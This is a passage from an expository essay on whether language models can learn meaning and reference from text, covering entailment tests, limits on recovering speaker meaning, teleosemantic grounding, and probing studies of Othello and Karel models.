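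Wu and colleagues then made the meaning of expressions in the language depend on context without changing how they looked. Under the new rules, "not T" makes any T in the expression joined to it mean false, and "not F" makes any F there mean true. "(not T) or (T or F)" is true under the usual rules but false under the new ones. The probe's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 79.9 per cent. A model with RoBERTa's design, which learns by filling gaps in text, did worse even with a more elaborate probe. Its accuracy was 63.8 per cent in the original language and at chance in the altered one.

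T and F can each be switched or not, which makes four cases, and a learner could store each expression's value in all four. The impossibility theorem therefore does not explain this drop. The altered rules are more complicated to apply, which alone might explain the lower score.

In English, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, even though both names refer to the same man. Wu and colleagues proved that a language with sentences like these can't be strongly transparent, assuming that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. They also tested the largest GPT-2 and BERT models on pairs such as wanting to meet Yuri Gagarin and wanting to meet the first person in space. After they blocked a shortcut based on the verb, the probes scored 50.4 and 51.0 per cent. But these models are very small by current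 standards, so their failure is only weak evidence about what can be learned from text.

### Reading entailment off probabilities

"I have two dogs" *entails* "I have a dog", because the second is true whenever the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, we can detect entailment from the probabilities of texts alone.

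Their simplest theorem assumes that speakers are equally likely to choose any sentence they believe. Suppose that a speaker is equally likely to own no dogs, one dog or two, and can only say "I have two dogs", say "I have a dog", or stop. Someone with two dogs has three truthful options each time, so any particular pair of sentences has a probability of ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. Someone with one dog has two options, and someone with none can only stop.

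| The text begins | No dogs | One dog | Two dogs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two dogs. I have a dog." | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.037 |
| "I have two dogs. I have two dogs." | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.037 |
| "I have a dog. I have two dogs." | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.037 |
| "I have a dog. I have a dog." | 0 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 0.120 |

According to the theorem, one sentence entails another exactly when speakers are as likely to follow it with the other as to repeat it. After "I have two dogs", speakers are as likely to say "I have a dog" as to repeat themselves, so the first sentence entails the second. After "I have a dog", they aren't as likely to say "I have two dogs" as to repeat themselves, so the entailment doesn't hold in reverse. Someone who didn't know what a dog was could work this out from the last column but, like the octopus with its coconuts, still wouldn't know what the word "dog" referred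 to.

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues proved a second theorem for speakers who try to be informative and brief, as Grice thought cooperative speakers do. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x and then y, and p(x$) for the probability that it consists of x and nothing more. If x entails y, then

p(xy) ÷ p(x$) = p(yy) ÷ p(y$).

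Roughly, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. The theorem was originally stated as holding in both directions, but according to a later erratum, the two sides can also be equal when y almost contradicts x. The theorem assumes that listeners take in everything they hear, so speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves.

Even for speakers like these, counting sentences isn't a practical way to get the probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Each extra word multiplies the number by 21, and ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never encountered, but the test also needs the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. People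 rarely do this in ordinary text, so training does little to make the model's estimate accurate. In a toy language with seven possible utterances, though, a simple model separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The test did better than chance on most of the datasets, and generally did better with models that predicted text more accurately. But the scores mostly went in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory predicts that people will tend to avoid saying what they have already implied, whereas the models gave entailed sentences higher scores than the others. Pairs in which the entailment depended on "and" or "or" followed the original prediction.

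One likely reason is that people repeat themselves much more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that followed from the five before them and found that between 0.24 per cent (on Wikipedia) and 1.88 per cent (in a collection of news articles) did. By their estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. Some of these sentences added emphasis, as when a reviewer who had just complained about a lemon in their beer wrote, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up a review or drew the conclusion of an argument. Another possible reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the models' probability estimates were wrong.

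These results are good evidence that the probabilities in a trained model contain information about entailment. They don't yet show how to extract it from text alone, because the researchers used pairs that people had already labelled to learn which direction of the test indicates entailment. Reversing the test everywhere wouldn't work either, because "and" and "or" need the unreversed test.

### The ceiling on recovering a speaker's meaning

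Entailment concerns conventional meaning. For speaker meaning, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) gives a more direct way to calculate what words leave out. In it, M stands for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance, and C for the context, which includes everything apart from the utterance, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they have said before.

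H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for someone who has only the utterance. H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the context too. The difference between them is I(M; C | U), the information that context adds. So

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

Suppose someone at dinner says "Pass me that" and is equally likely to want the salt, the pepper or the bread. The words don't narrow the choice, so H(M | U) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the speaker is clearly pointing at the salt, H(M | U, C) is 0 and context supplies all 1.585 bits. If the pointing is vague and leaves the salt and the pepper equally likely, H(M | U, C) is 1 bit and context supplies 0.585.

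A language model that receives only the utterance computes its internal vectors from it, so the vectors can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. Cheng and Cotterell then use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to turn uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are k possible meanings and p is the probability of recovering the right one, then

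p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] ÷ log₂(k − 1),

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Since p is on both sides, we have to look for the largest value that satisfies the inequality, usually with a computer.

In the dinner example, k is 3, so log₂(k − 1) is 1. If p is 1/2, H₂(p) is 1 and the right-hand side is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415, so 1/2 is too high. If p is 1/3, H₂(p) is 0.918 and the right-hand side is 1 − (1.585 − 0.918), which is 1/3. The ceiling is therefore 1/3, no better than picking one of the three at random, and no amount of training text could raise it.

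### Missing pronouns and dark reds

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the limits on artificial languages, in which some utterances determined the meaning and others were useless without the context. They then tested human language with six models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained on text alone and three on both text and images. For each model, they trained a small network to recover the speaker's meaning from the model's vectors, and reported the best result they got.

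One test used Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun if the listener can fill it in. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Six models were tested on 904,996 lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3 per cent of them. The models had to choose the right pronoun out of 12 without seeing the programme or the surrounding lines. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there, and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Cheng and Cotterell calculated a ceiling of 93 per cent (their text also gives 94). All six models stayed below it, and none did much better than the baseline.

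The ceiling can't explain why the models didn't score higher. Copying alone gets 79.7 per cent of the lines right, so the baseline must have guessed about 26 per cent of the dropped pronouns correctly. It would have needed about 66 per cent to reach an overall score of 0.93. The true ceiling for whole lines may also be higher than 0.93, because Cheng and Cotterell calculated it as if the only clue were the pronoun, or the gap where it should be, while the models could read the whole line. For example, the question mark in "Have chewing gum?" makes "you" more likely than "I".

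The other test used a game in which two people see the same three patches of colour. One describes a patch, for instance as "Darkish red", and the other tries to click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The models received only the description and had to place the colour in a three-dimensional space, with each dimension scaled from 0 to 1. A guess counted as right if it was within 0.2 of the true colour. The calculated ceiling was 0.70, and again every model scored below it.

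Fano's inequality applies to a finite list of meanings, but colours are continuous, so Cheng and Cotterell pick landmark colours at least twice the tolerance apart and replace each colour with the nearest landmark. Their proof assumes that a guess within the tolerance always has the same nearest landmark as the true colour, which is false for colours near the border between two landmarks.

A small example shows that the theorem fails as a result. Take shades of grey from 0 to 2, with a tolerance of 0.5 and landmarks at 0, 1 and 2. Suppose people only talk about the shades 0.45, 0.55, 1.45 and 1.55, equally often, and call the lower two "light" and the upper two "dark". A listener who guesses 0.5 for "light" and 1.5 for "dark" is always within the tolerance. But each word leaves two landmarks equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.77. So 0.70 isn't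 a proven limit for the colour game. That figure also depends on how well a trained classifier could predict the landmarks, since Cheng and Cotterell used its errors to estimate the remaining uncertainty. The theorem for finite lists doesn't fail in this way.

### What a reader of one line can know

Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling limits how well anyone can recover what a speaker meant from a line without its context. Despite their paper's title, it isn't really a limit on learning a language. A native speaker of Mandarin who read a single subtitle without its context would face the same limit, and nobody would conclude that she didn't know what the words meant. Cheng and Cotterell argue that a system can't learn what it can't represent. That is true of the speaker meaning of such a line, but a model could still learn the conventional meaning of every word in it. It could also learn how listeners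 use context to fill in a missing pronoun, and do so itself once it had the context.

Often it does have some of the context. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of C, and a chatbot can read earlier conversation. We can split the context into the earlier text, L, and the rest of the situation, S. The information that context adds then splits too:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; L | U) + I(M; S | U, L).

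If someone has just typed "This soup needs salt", "Pass me that" becomes fairly easy to interpret, so H(M | U, L) is close to 0 and the ceiling is close to 1. The last term, what the situation adds to the whole text, is the only one a text-only model can't recover. It may be large at a dinner table, but is probably much smaller in a newspaper article, because the journalist was writing for people who weren't there.

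A high score in these experiments wouldn't prove much either. In about four-fifths of the subtitles the pronoun is printed in the line, so the small network can recover it if the model's vectors preserve which word was there. Cheng and Cotterell say that decoding a meaning from a model's vectors is necessary for the model to use that meaning, but not sufficient. A small network might find the right pronoun in vectors that have no effect on what the model writes next.

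## When is a learned internal state about something in the world?

An internal state is about something only if it can misrepresent that thing. Carrying information isn't enough, since smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. So a researcher who can read a fact about dogs off a model's vectors hasn't yet shown that the vectors are about dogs.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state inside a language model can be about dogs, without anybody interpreting it that way, if training selected the state because it carried information about dogs. They posted the paper in 2023, and the final version appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in 2026.

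### What selection adds to information

The theory builds on *teleosemantics*, an approach that derives content from function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but on the dominant account of functions, only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts today only because earlier hearts pumped blood. A function also provides a standard for failure, so a heart has failed if it stops pumping but not if it beats silently.

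Frogs are the usual example of how a state can get its content from its function. A pattern of activity in the brains of ancestral frogs carried information about flies, and frogs that had it ate better and left more offspring. The pattern therefore has the function of carrying information about flies. When a pellet sets it off and the frog snaps, the pattern has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Learning can give a state a function in the same way within one animal's lifetime.

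Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from this tradition:

1. *Information:* the state correlates with the thing because a chain of causes connects them.
2. *Selection:* the state arose or persisted because carrying that information led to success.

The system also has to use the state as a source of information. A pattern that tracked talk of dogs perfectly but had no effect on the model's output wouldn't represent dogs for the model.

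They separate this from other relations that researchers call grounding. For the word "dog", the five kinds are:

- *referential* grounding, which connects a representation to dogs themselves;
- *sensorimotor* grounding, which connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a stored image of a dog;
- *relational* grounding, which connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
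- *communicative* grounding, which is what two speakers do when they check that they mean the same dog;
- *epistemic* grounding, which connects it to a store of facts, like the medical rules that MYCIN, a diagnostic program from the 1970s, searched for possible blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, of five kinds of grounding, only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world. The other four connect representations to other representations, which doesn't explain how any of them came to be about something. The exceptions are words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

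They count Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem as sensorimotor and reject it on these grounds. That rejection seems too quick. Horses cause the images in Harnad's scheme, and his network learns from named examples to tell horses from mules. If it keeps the features that help it tell them apart, those features appear to meet both conditions.

### Information that arrives through text

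Dogs affect a text-only model only indirectly. They affect people, people write about them, and the text affects the model's parameters. A state in the model can still carry information about the world. Suppose that it rains in a village on half of all days, that a diarist records the weather correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that a state in a model matches the diary 90 per cent of the time. Each diary entry provides about 0.53 bits of information about the weather. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's state matches the weather on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of days and provides about 0.32 bits.

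People also depend on chains of testimony. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet our statements about it are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a model as one more link in such a chain. The comparison has limits, because someone who reads about uranium has usually handled metal and felt heat, and the reading adds to that earlier contact with the world. In their Brains Blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they grant that a model's complete dependence on other people is "a substantial difference from the biological case". They think this affects how a model's states get their content, not whether they have any.

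### Selection for true answers

The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model can predict text correctly by repeating a false claim that people often write. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training to argue that models meet it.

Suppose the judges who rank a model's answers always prefer the more truthful one. A model with internal states that carry information about how long dogs live will give the preferred answer more often, so post-training favours those states. Success now depends on dogs' actual lifespans as well as on what people tend to write. If the same states later lead the model to write "forty years", they have failed to do what training selected them for, and so misrepresented the facts. The model doesn't have to be reliable for its states to be about dogs' lifespans.

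The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is a relatively marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if their having content depended on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters, since very simple animals have states with content. That is a good answer to the objection as stated, but most of what a model can do with the word "dog" comes from pre-training, and post-training hasn't selected a state if it merely leaves that state alone. The argument requires states that post-training would have weakened or changed if they had been less informative about the world, and showing that takes an experiment on a particular model.

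In post-training, judges can reward only what they believe is right. Suppose they are right about 90 of 100 questions. A state that tracked the truth would lead to the preferred answer 90 times, while one that tracked the judges' opinions would do so 100 times, so post-training would favour the second. Similarly, a pattern in a frog's brain could represent flies or just small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries about a state's exact content as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Still, a state about dogs would explain different errors from a state about what judges believe about dogs. The case that a state is about the world is strongest when the reward doesn't depend on opinion, for example when a program tests a model's code by running it.

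### Do people supply the success?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that selection history can explain why a frog's internal state is about something in the world, but not why a language model's would be. A frog whose prey detector fires at shadows goes hungry. A model faces no such test, because training selects it for producing acceptable language. On this view, any connection between that selection and the world comes from the human raters, who know things such as dogs from encountering them.

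Whether people decide what counts as success doesn't seem to matter much. A handler may reward a sniffer dog for sitting beside bags that contain explosives. The dog then acquires a state about explosives, or at least their smell, even though the handler chose the task. The more important difference between the dog and a text-only model is that the dog smells the bag, while the model receives information about the things it writes about only through people.

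Cojocariu thinks grounding consists of this contact. A cat tracking a mouse is connected to it without language, and a child has interacted with cats before learning the word "cat". The word then becomes coordinated with those experiences. This is a plausible account of how children learn "cat", but it is less convincing for "uranium" or "Napoleon", which nearly everyone first learns about through words. Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If so, we can't tell from a model's fluent answers whether it is grounded.

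In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that the internal states of a PID controller also guide successful behaviour. Such a controller is a simple device that might keep an oven at 200 degrees by responding to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. People tune it and judge whether it works, just as they do with a language model. The theory probably has to accept that some controllers have states with content. If engineers kept a circuit because it registered the oven's temperature, a stuck reading would misrepresent that temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they also attribute content to cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. But it shows how little they claim when they say a model's state refers to something.

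Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causes don't change this. The selection condition is meant to separate representation from mere correlation, which it does by making error possible. It isn't meant to add understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having contentful states doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The edge-detecting cells, for example, don't understand edges. Stegemann also makes the stronger claim that causes could never amount to meaning. If so, the frog's internal states would lack meaning too, as well as the model's.

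### Identical models with different histories

If content depends on history, two systems could be identical today and differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would give the same answers, for example about how long dogs live. But they hold that its states would have no content, because no training would have made some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a short period of training could begin to give its states content.

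They also consider a model that has had only pre-training but happens to have the same parameters as one that has also had post-training. The first model would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content the second gets from post-training.

On this view, what a state is about depends heavily on its history, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert left out of their definition of semantic information. The lucky model's history makes no difference to an engineer who wants to predict what it will write.

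*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's functions come from the purposes for which people design, deploy or use it, rather than from its training history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if developers trained it only to predict text. A part of the model has the function of doing whatever it does to help with that job, even if nobody knows about the part. Roman builders, for example, wanted concrete that would withstand seawater, and theirs did because its minerals formed plate-like structures that the builders couldn't have conceived of. According to the proposal, the minerals still had the function of forming those structures.

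This proposal suits researchers who look inside models, since they usually want to explain how well a model does its current job. It also allows the lucky duplicate to have content as soon as someone uses it. But content then depends on users, as with Dennett's drinks machine. If one person uses a chatbot for facts and another uses it to write comic nonsense, the same state could misrepresent dogs for the first user and not for the second. The proposal may work well for engineering, but it doesn't give a model original content.

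### A board inside a model

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough to give a model internal states about the world, because keeping track of what a text describes can be the most efficient way to predict it. Suppose people can describe each of ten situations in 1,000 ways, and the answers to 1,000 questions depend only on the situation. Memorising an answer for every description and question would take 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million entries. A system that first identified the situation would need 10,000 entries to match descriptions with situations and 10 × 1,000 to store each situation's answers, or 20,000 in all.

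Their main example is the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move must sandwich some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or E6. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the information that C4 is next to C5.

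After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Another model, trained without any games that began with C5 (one of the four possible openings), had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, so it couldn't have relied on memorised games.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's vectors. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares at the model's best layer. To check whether the model used this information, they altered its vectors in the middle of a game until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions tended to shift towards moves that would have been legal on the altered board.

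*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the probe with an analogy. Two people are playing Othello when an unseen listener starts calling out legal moves. The players later find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their board, and conclude that the listener has been keeping track of the game. Li and colleagues' alteration of the vectors is like swapping one seed and checking whether the next call changes.

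This is strong evidence that the model has and uses a state that tracks the position. It is weaker evidence that the state is about anything beyond the text. An Othello position follows from the list of moves, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the list. If scribes sometimes wrote down the wrong square, the actual position would sometimes differ from the one the list implies. Later moves would still depend on where the disc really was, so the most useful state for prediction would be one that corrected the scribe's mistakes. A program generated the 20 million random games, so they contained no such mistakes and involved no physical discs.

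Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case, because Othello, unlike ordinary text, has fixed rules and a short list of things to track. They claim only that prediction may select for contentful states in limited domains.

### A robot between two pictures

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) provides a richer test, using programs in Karel, a teaching language whose instructions steer a robot around a grid. Each training text contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and then the program that produced them. The 500,000 training programs were 6 to 10 instructions long. Given 10,000 new sets of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

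The texts showed where the robot started and where it ended up, but not what happened in between. Suppose the robot starts facing north and the program is "move, turnRight, move". The robot goes one square north, turns to face east, and goes one square east. The text doesn't show where the robot was after the first move or which way it faced after the turn.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's heading, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle was in front of it, as the model wrote each instruction. The simplest probe was 63.2 per cent accurate and the most complex 82.3 per cent. In the second half of the model's training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

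Another test was whether probes could predict where the robot would be after instructions that the model hadn't written yet. The best probe scored 79.2 per cent for one instruction ahead and 77.3 per cent for two. Somebody who knew the robot's present state perfectly and assumed it wouldn't change would score 83.9 and 75.6 per cent, so these figures are only slight evidence that the model plans ahead.

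Jin and Rinard's results show that a model can learn to track intermediate program states that never appear in its training text. These states are part of what computer scientists mean by the semantics of a program. The results don't directly contradict Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on Java code alone, because Jin and Rinard included inputs and outputs in the training text.

### Who did the decoding?

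A probe learns from labels that researchers supply, so its success may come from those labels rather than from information in the model's vectors. For example, the probe may memorise the labels. A linear probe can separate almost any 513 vectors of 512 numbers, the length used in Li and colleagues' model, into two groups in every possible way. Both teams guarded against memorisation by testing their probes on new vectors.

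A subtler danger is that the probe, rather than the model, computes the board. If the vectors stored only the list of Othello moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules from the researchers' labels and use them to reconstruct the board. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a model with random parameters. It got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 1.7 per cent for the trained model. Training had clearly made the board easier to read from the vectors, though this might be because the trained model stored the moves more neatly.

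Jin and Rinard designed a control for that possibility. They changed the meanings of Karel's instructions so that, for example, "move" might mean turning left and "turnLeft" might mean stepping forward. They then worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes on those labels. If the vectors held only a record of the instructions, a probe should have learned to apply the new meanings about as well as the original ones. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model had already partly interpreted the programs according to the original meanings.

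A probe can find information that a model never uses. Interventions can test whether the model uses it, because changing unused information wouldn't change the model's next move. As Millière and Buckner explain, changing the Othello model's internal state changed its predictions, which shows that the state plays a causal role in the model's output.

The choice of labels still affects what researchers find. Li and colleagues tried linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and never got the error below 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels "black" and "white". The model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

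Let m be +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = +1. A linear probe can't compute that product because it gives m a fixed weight, while m = +1 means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next. Linear probes worked well with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding a simple vector to the model's state was enough to control its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with labels of this kind succeeds even on a single-layer model.

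Later work relied less on researchers' labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy for all seven in what they call unsupervised grounding.

None of these methods can settle what a state is about. Changing the state for square E6 has the same effect whether we say the state is about a disc, an entry in a computer's memory or a pattern in a list of moves. Calling it "the state of E6" is less arbitrary than the innkeeper's labels for the lanterns, because it lets us correctly predict what will happen if someone changes the state. To choose between the disc and the memory entry, we need a theory of content, such as one based on what the state tracked during training.

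### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world, such as dogs, without a camera or a body, because post-training on text can meet both conditions for reference. They also argue that having a camera or a body isn't enough, because a system could receive images without training ever having selected its states for tracking things in the world.

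Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP receives information about dogs through photographs, but it succeeds in training whenever it pairs an image with the right caption. They therefore doubt that training selects for internal states about anything beyond the matching task.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. The Othello model also had a narrow task, and they say it has states about the board because tracking the board helped it with that task. Tracking dogs likewise helps CLIP match the caption "our dog at the beach" with the right photograph, since people usually write such captions because there was a dog. Matching should therefore be able to select for a state about dogs if prediction can select for one about a disc.

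The argument about bodies is more persuasive. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can perform, but developers don't adjust the language model when the robot drops something, so attaching the robot doesn't change what the model's states are about. Other systems, such as RT-2, learn to turn images and instructions into movements. Their training favours states that help the robot to grasp the right object, so the object helps to determine what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent example.

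On this theory, a text-only model could refer to dogs without being able to find one in a photograph, just as people can talk about lurchers or enriched uranium without being able to recognise either. Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential competence concerns abilities, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what a state is about. A model could therefore fail Bender and Koller's photograph test and still meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions.

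### Contents that people wouldn't recognise

A model's training is very different from a human life, so its states may not correspond to human concepts. In their 2026 commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of these states may be partly or fully "alien". For example, post-training might produce a single state that tracks whatever raters tend to penalise, from wrong doses of medicine to insults. Probes for "medicine" and "insult" would each pick up part of it, and researchers might mistake it for two familiar concepts. The Othello model's "mine" and "yours" are a mild case, since people understand these categories easily but didn't think of them first.

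Psychologists have asked people to rate how strongly thousands of words relate to each of the senses, to movement and to emotion. A 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared such ratings with ones from language models. According to *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), models came close to people on dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement, but less close on sensory and motor ones. An earlier study found that training on images as well as text brought models closer to people for concrete words but helped little with abstract ones.

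Chlapanis and colleagues studied abstract concepts, such as justice, which don't refer to any single thing that people can see or touch. They asked 21 models to list four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, a task people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. They then measured the correlation between the models and the people in which words they used each category for. A correlation of 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The best model scored about 0.37, while two groups of people would score about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the corresponding scores were 0.33 and 0.91.

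The models produced too many verbal associations and too few feelings. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Another language model sorted the answers, but the scores hardly changed when people re-sorted those from three leading models.

The gap was much smaller when the models rated words directly. For 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality, the best model scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening a feature made a model list more properties of the matching kind. So the models have much of the information about how abstract words relate to feeling and experience, but don't use it as people do when they answer freely.

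These studies suggest that a model can use a word correctly while organising information about the word differently from its human readers. They don't show that the model's states fail to refer, since two people can have very different associations with Paris and still be talking about the same city. The human ceilings also come from comparing groups, and one person's four answers would match a group's average less closely.

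In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the physicist Rhee builds an account of reference around variation in what a word calls up for different people. Rhee accepts that reference can pass from people to models through text, but thinks it misleading to picture a word hooking onto an object. "Paris" may call up the Louvre for one person and a childhood trip for another. They share a *referential profile*, an organised set of abilities and dispositions that includes telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, drawing the right inferences, recognising mistakes, and accepting correction after saying that Paris is the capital of Germany. Human profiles draw on memory, perception and feeling. A model's profile would consist of numerical patterns learned in training from what people wrote, and the context would determine which parts become active.

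This helps to explain how a model selects the right Paris mid-conversation, which the information and selection conditions alone don't. But a profile is close to a conceptual role, and something still has to make it a profile of that particular city. For Rhee, the link comes from the people who visited, mapped and argued about Paris and left traces of this in text, so Rhee calls a model's reference "derivative". That reference would still differ from the meaning of a knot in a handkerchief, which the owner can change from week to week. If a reader took the model's Paris profile to be about Berlin, the model would still place the Louvre in Paris.

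## Can the pattern of relations among representations fix what they refer to?

The equation f = ma fits electric circuits as well as moving bodies, but it relates only three terms. English has hundreds of thousands of words, and perhaps only one way of assigning them to things would fit all the relations among them. If so, a text-only model that had learned those relations would have much of the information needed to work out which word refers to which thing.

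### Three words and three animals

Suppose a traveller has a large collection of texts in an unknown language and knows that "mip", "tov" and "sul" are its words for dog, wolf and horse, but not which is which. From photographs, the traveller judges that dog and wolf are 1 unit apart, wolf and horse 2, and dog and horse 2.5. From the contexts in which the words occur, the traveller judges that "mip" and "tov" are 1 unit apart, "tov" and "sul" 2, and "mip" and "sul" 2.5. There are six ways to match the words with the animals. Only one gets every distance right: "mip" is dog, "tov" is wolf and "sul" is horse. Each of the other five gets at least two distances wrong.

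Now suppose the distances are 1, 1 and 2. The wolf is halfway between the other two animals, so "tov" still has to be the wolf. But "mip" could be the dog and "sul" the horse, or the other way round, and both matches fit all the distances. More text and more photographs won't help if the distances stay the same, but hearing someone call a dog "mip" would show which match is right.

A nearly symmetrical pattern can be worse than a symmetrical one, because it can favor the wrong match. Suppose "mip" means dog, "tov" means wolf and "sul" means horse. In the photographs, dog and wolf are 1 unit apart, wolf and horse are 1.1 apart, and dog and horse are 2 apart. The texts describe the animals a little differently, so "mip" and "tov" are 1.1 apart, "tov" and "sul" are 1 apart, and "mip" and "sul" are 2 apart. The distances then fit perfectly when "mip" is matched with horse and "sul" with dog,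 but not when the words are matched correctly.

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two models that represent the same data. Someone who has both sets of vectors, but doesn't know how they pair up, can recover the pairing only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no way of rearranging the data points that changes neither the distances between them nor how common each region of the data is. Frequencies can therefore settle a match that distances alone leave open. If people photographed and wrote about dogs more than horses, the traveller could tell "mip" from "sul" even with distances of 1, 1 and 2, just as an outsider who knows which attack is more common can guess the lantern code.

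Their main illustration is a sphere. If data points cover it evenly, any rotation leaves the pattern unchanged, so there are infinitely many equally good matches. If the points bunch up around one spot, only rotations about that spot and reflections through it remain. A second, smaller bunch elsewhere leaves a single reflection, and a third bunch, off the line joining the first two, removes it. Syrota and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small change to the data can destroy a symmetry, and that once it is gone, sufficiently small changes cannot restore it. Perfect mirror images should therefore be rare in real data, though near misses, like 1 and 1.1, could still be common.

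The theorem assumes that both models keep every distinction in the data and measure distance the same way. Captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, so the theorem doesn't cover words and pictures. Syrota and colleagues treat models of a single kind of data as the case to settle first.

### Teapots that bark

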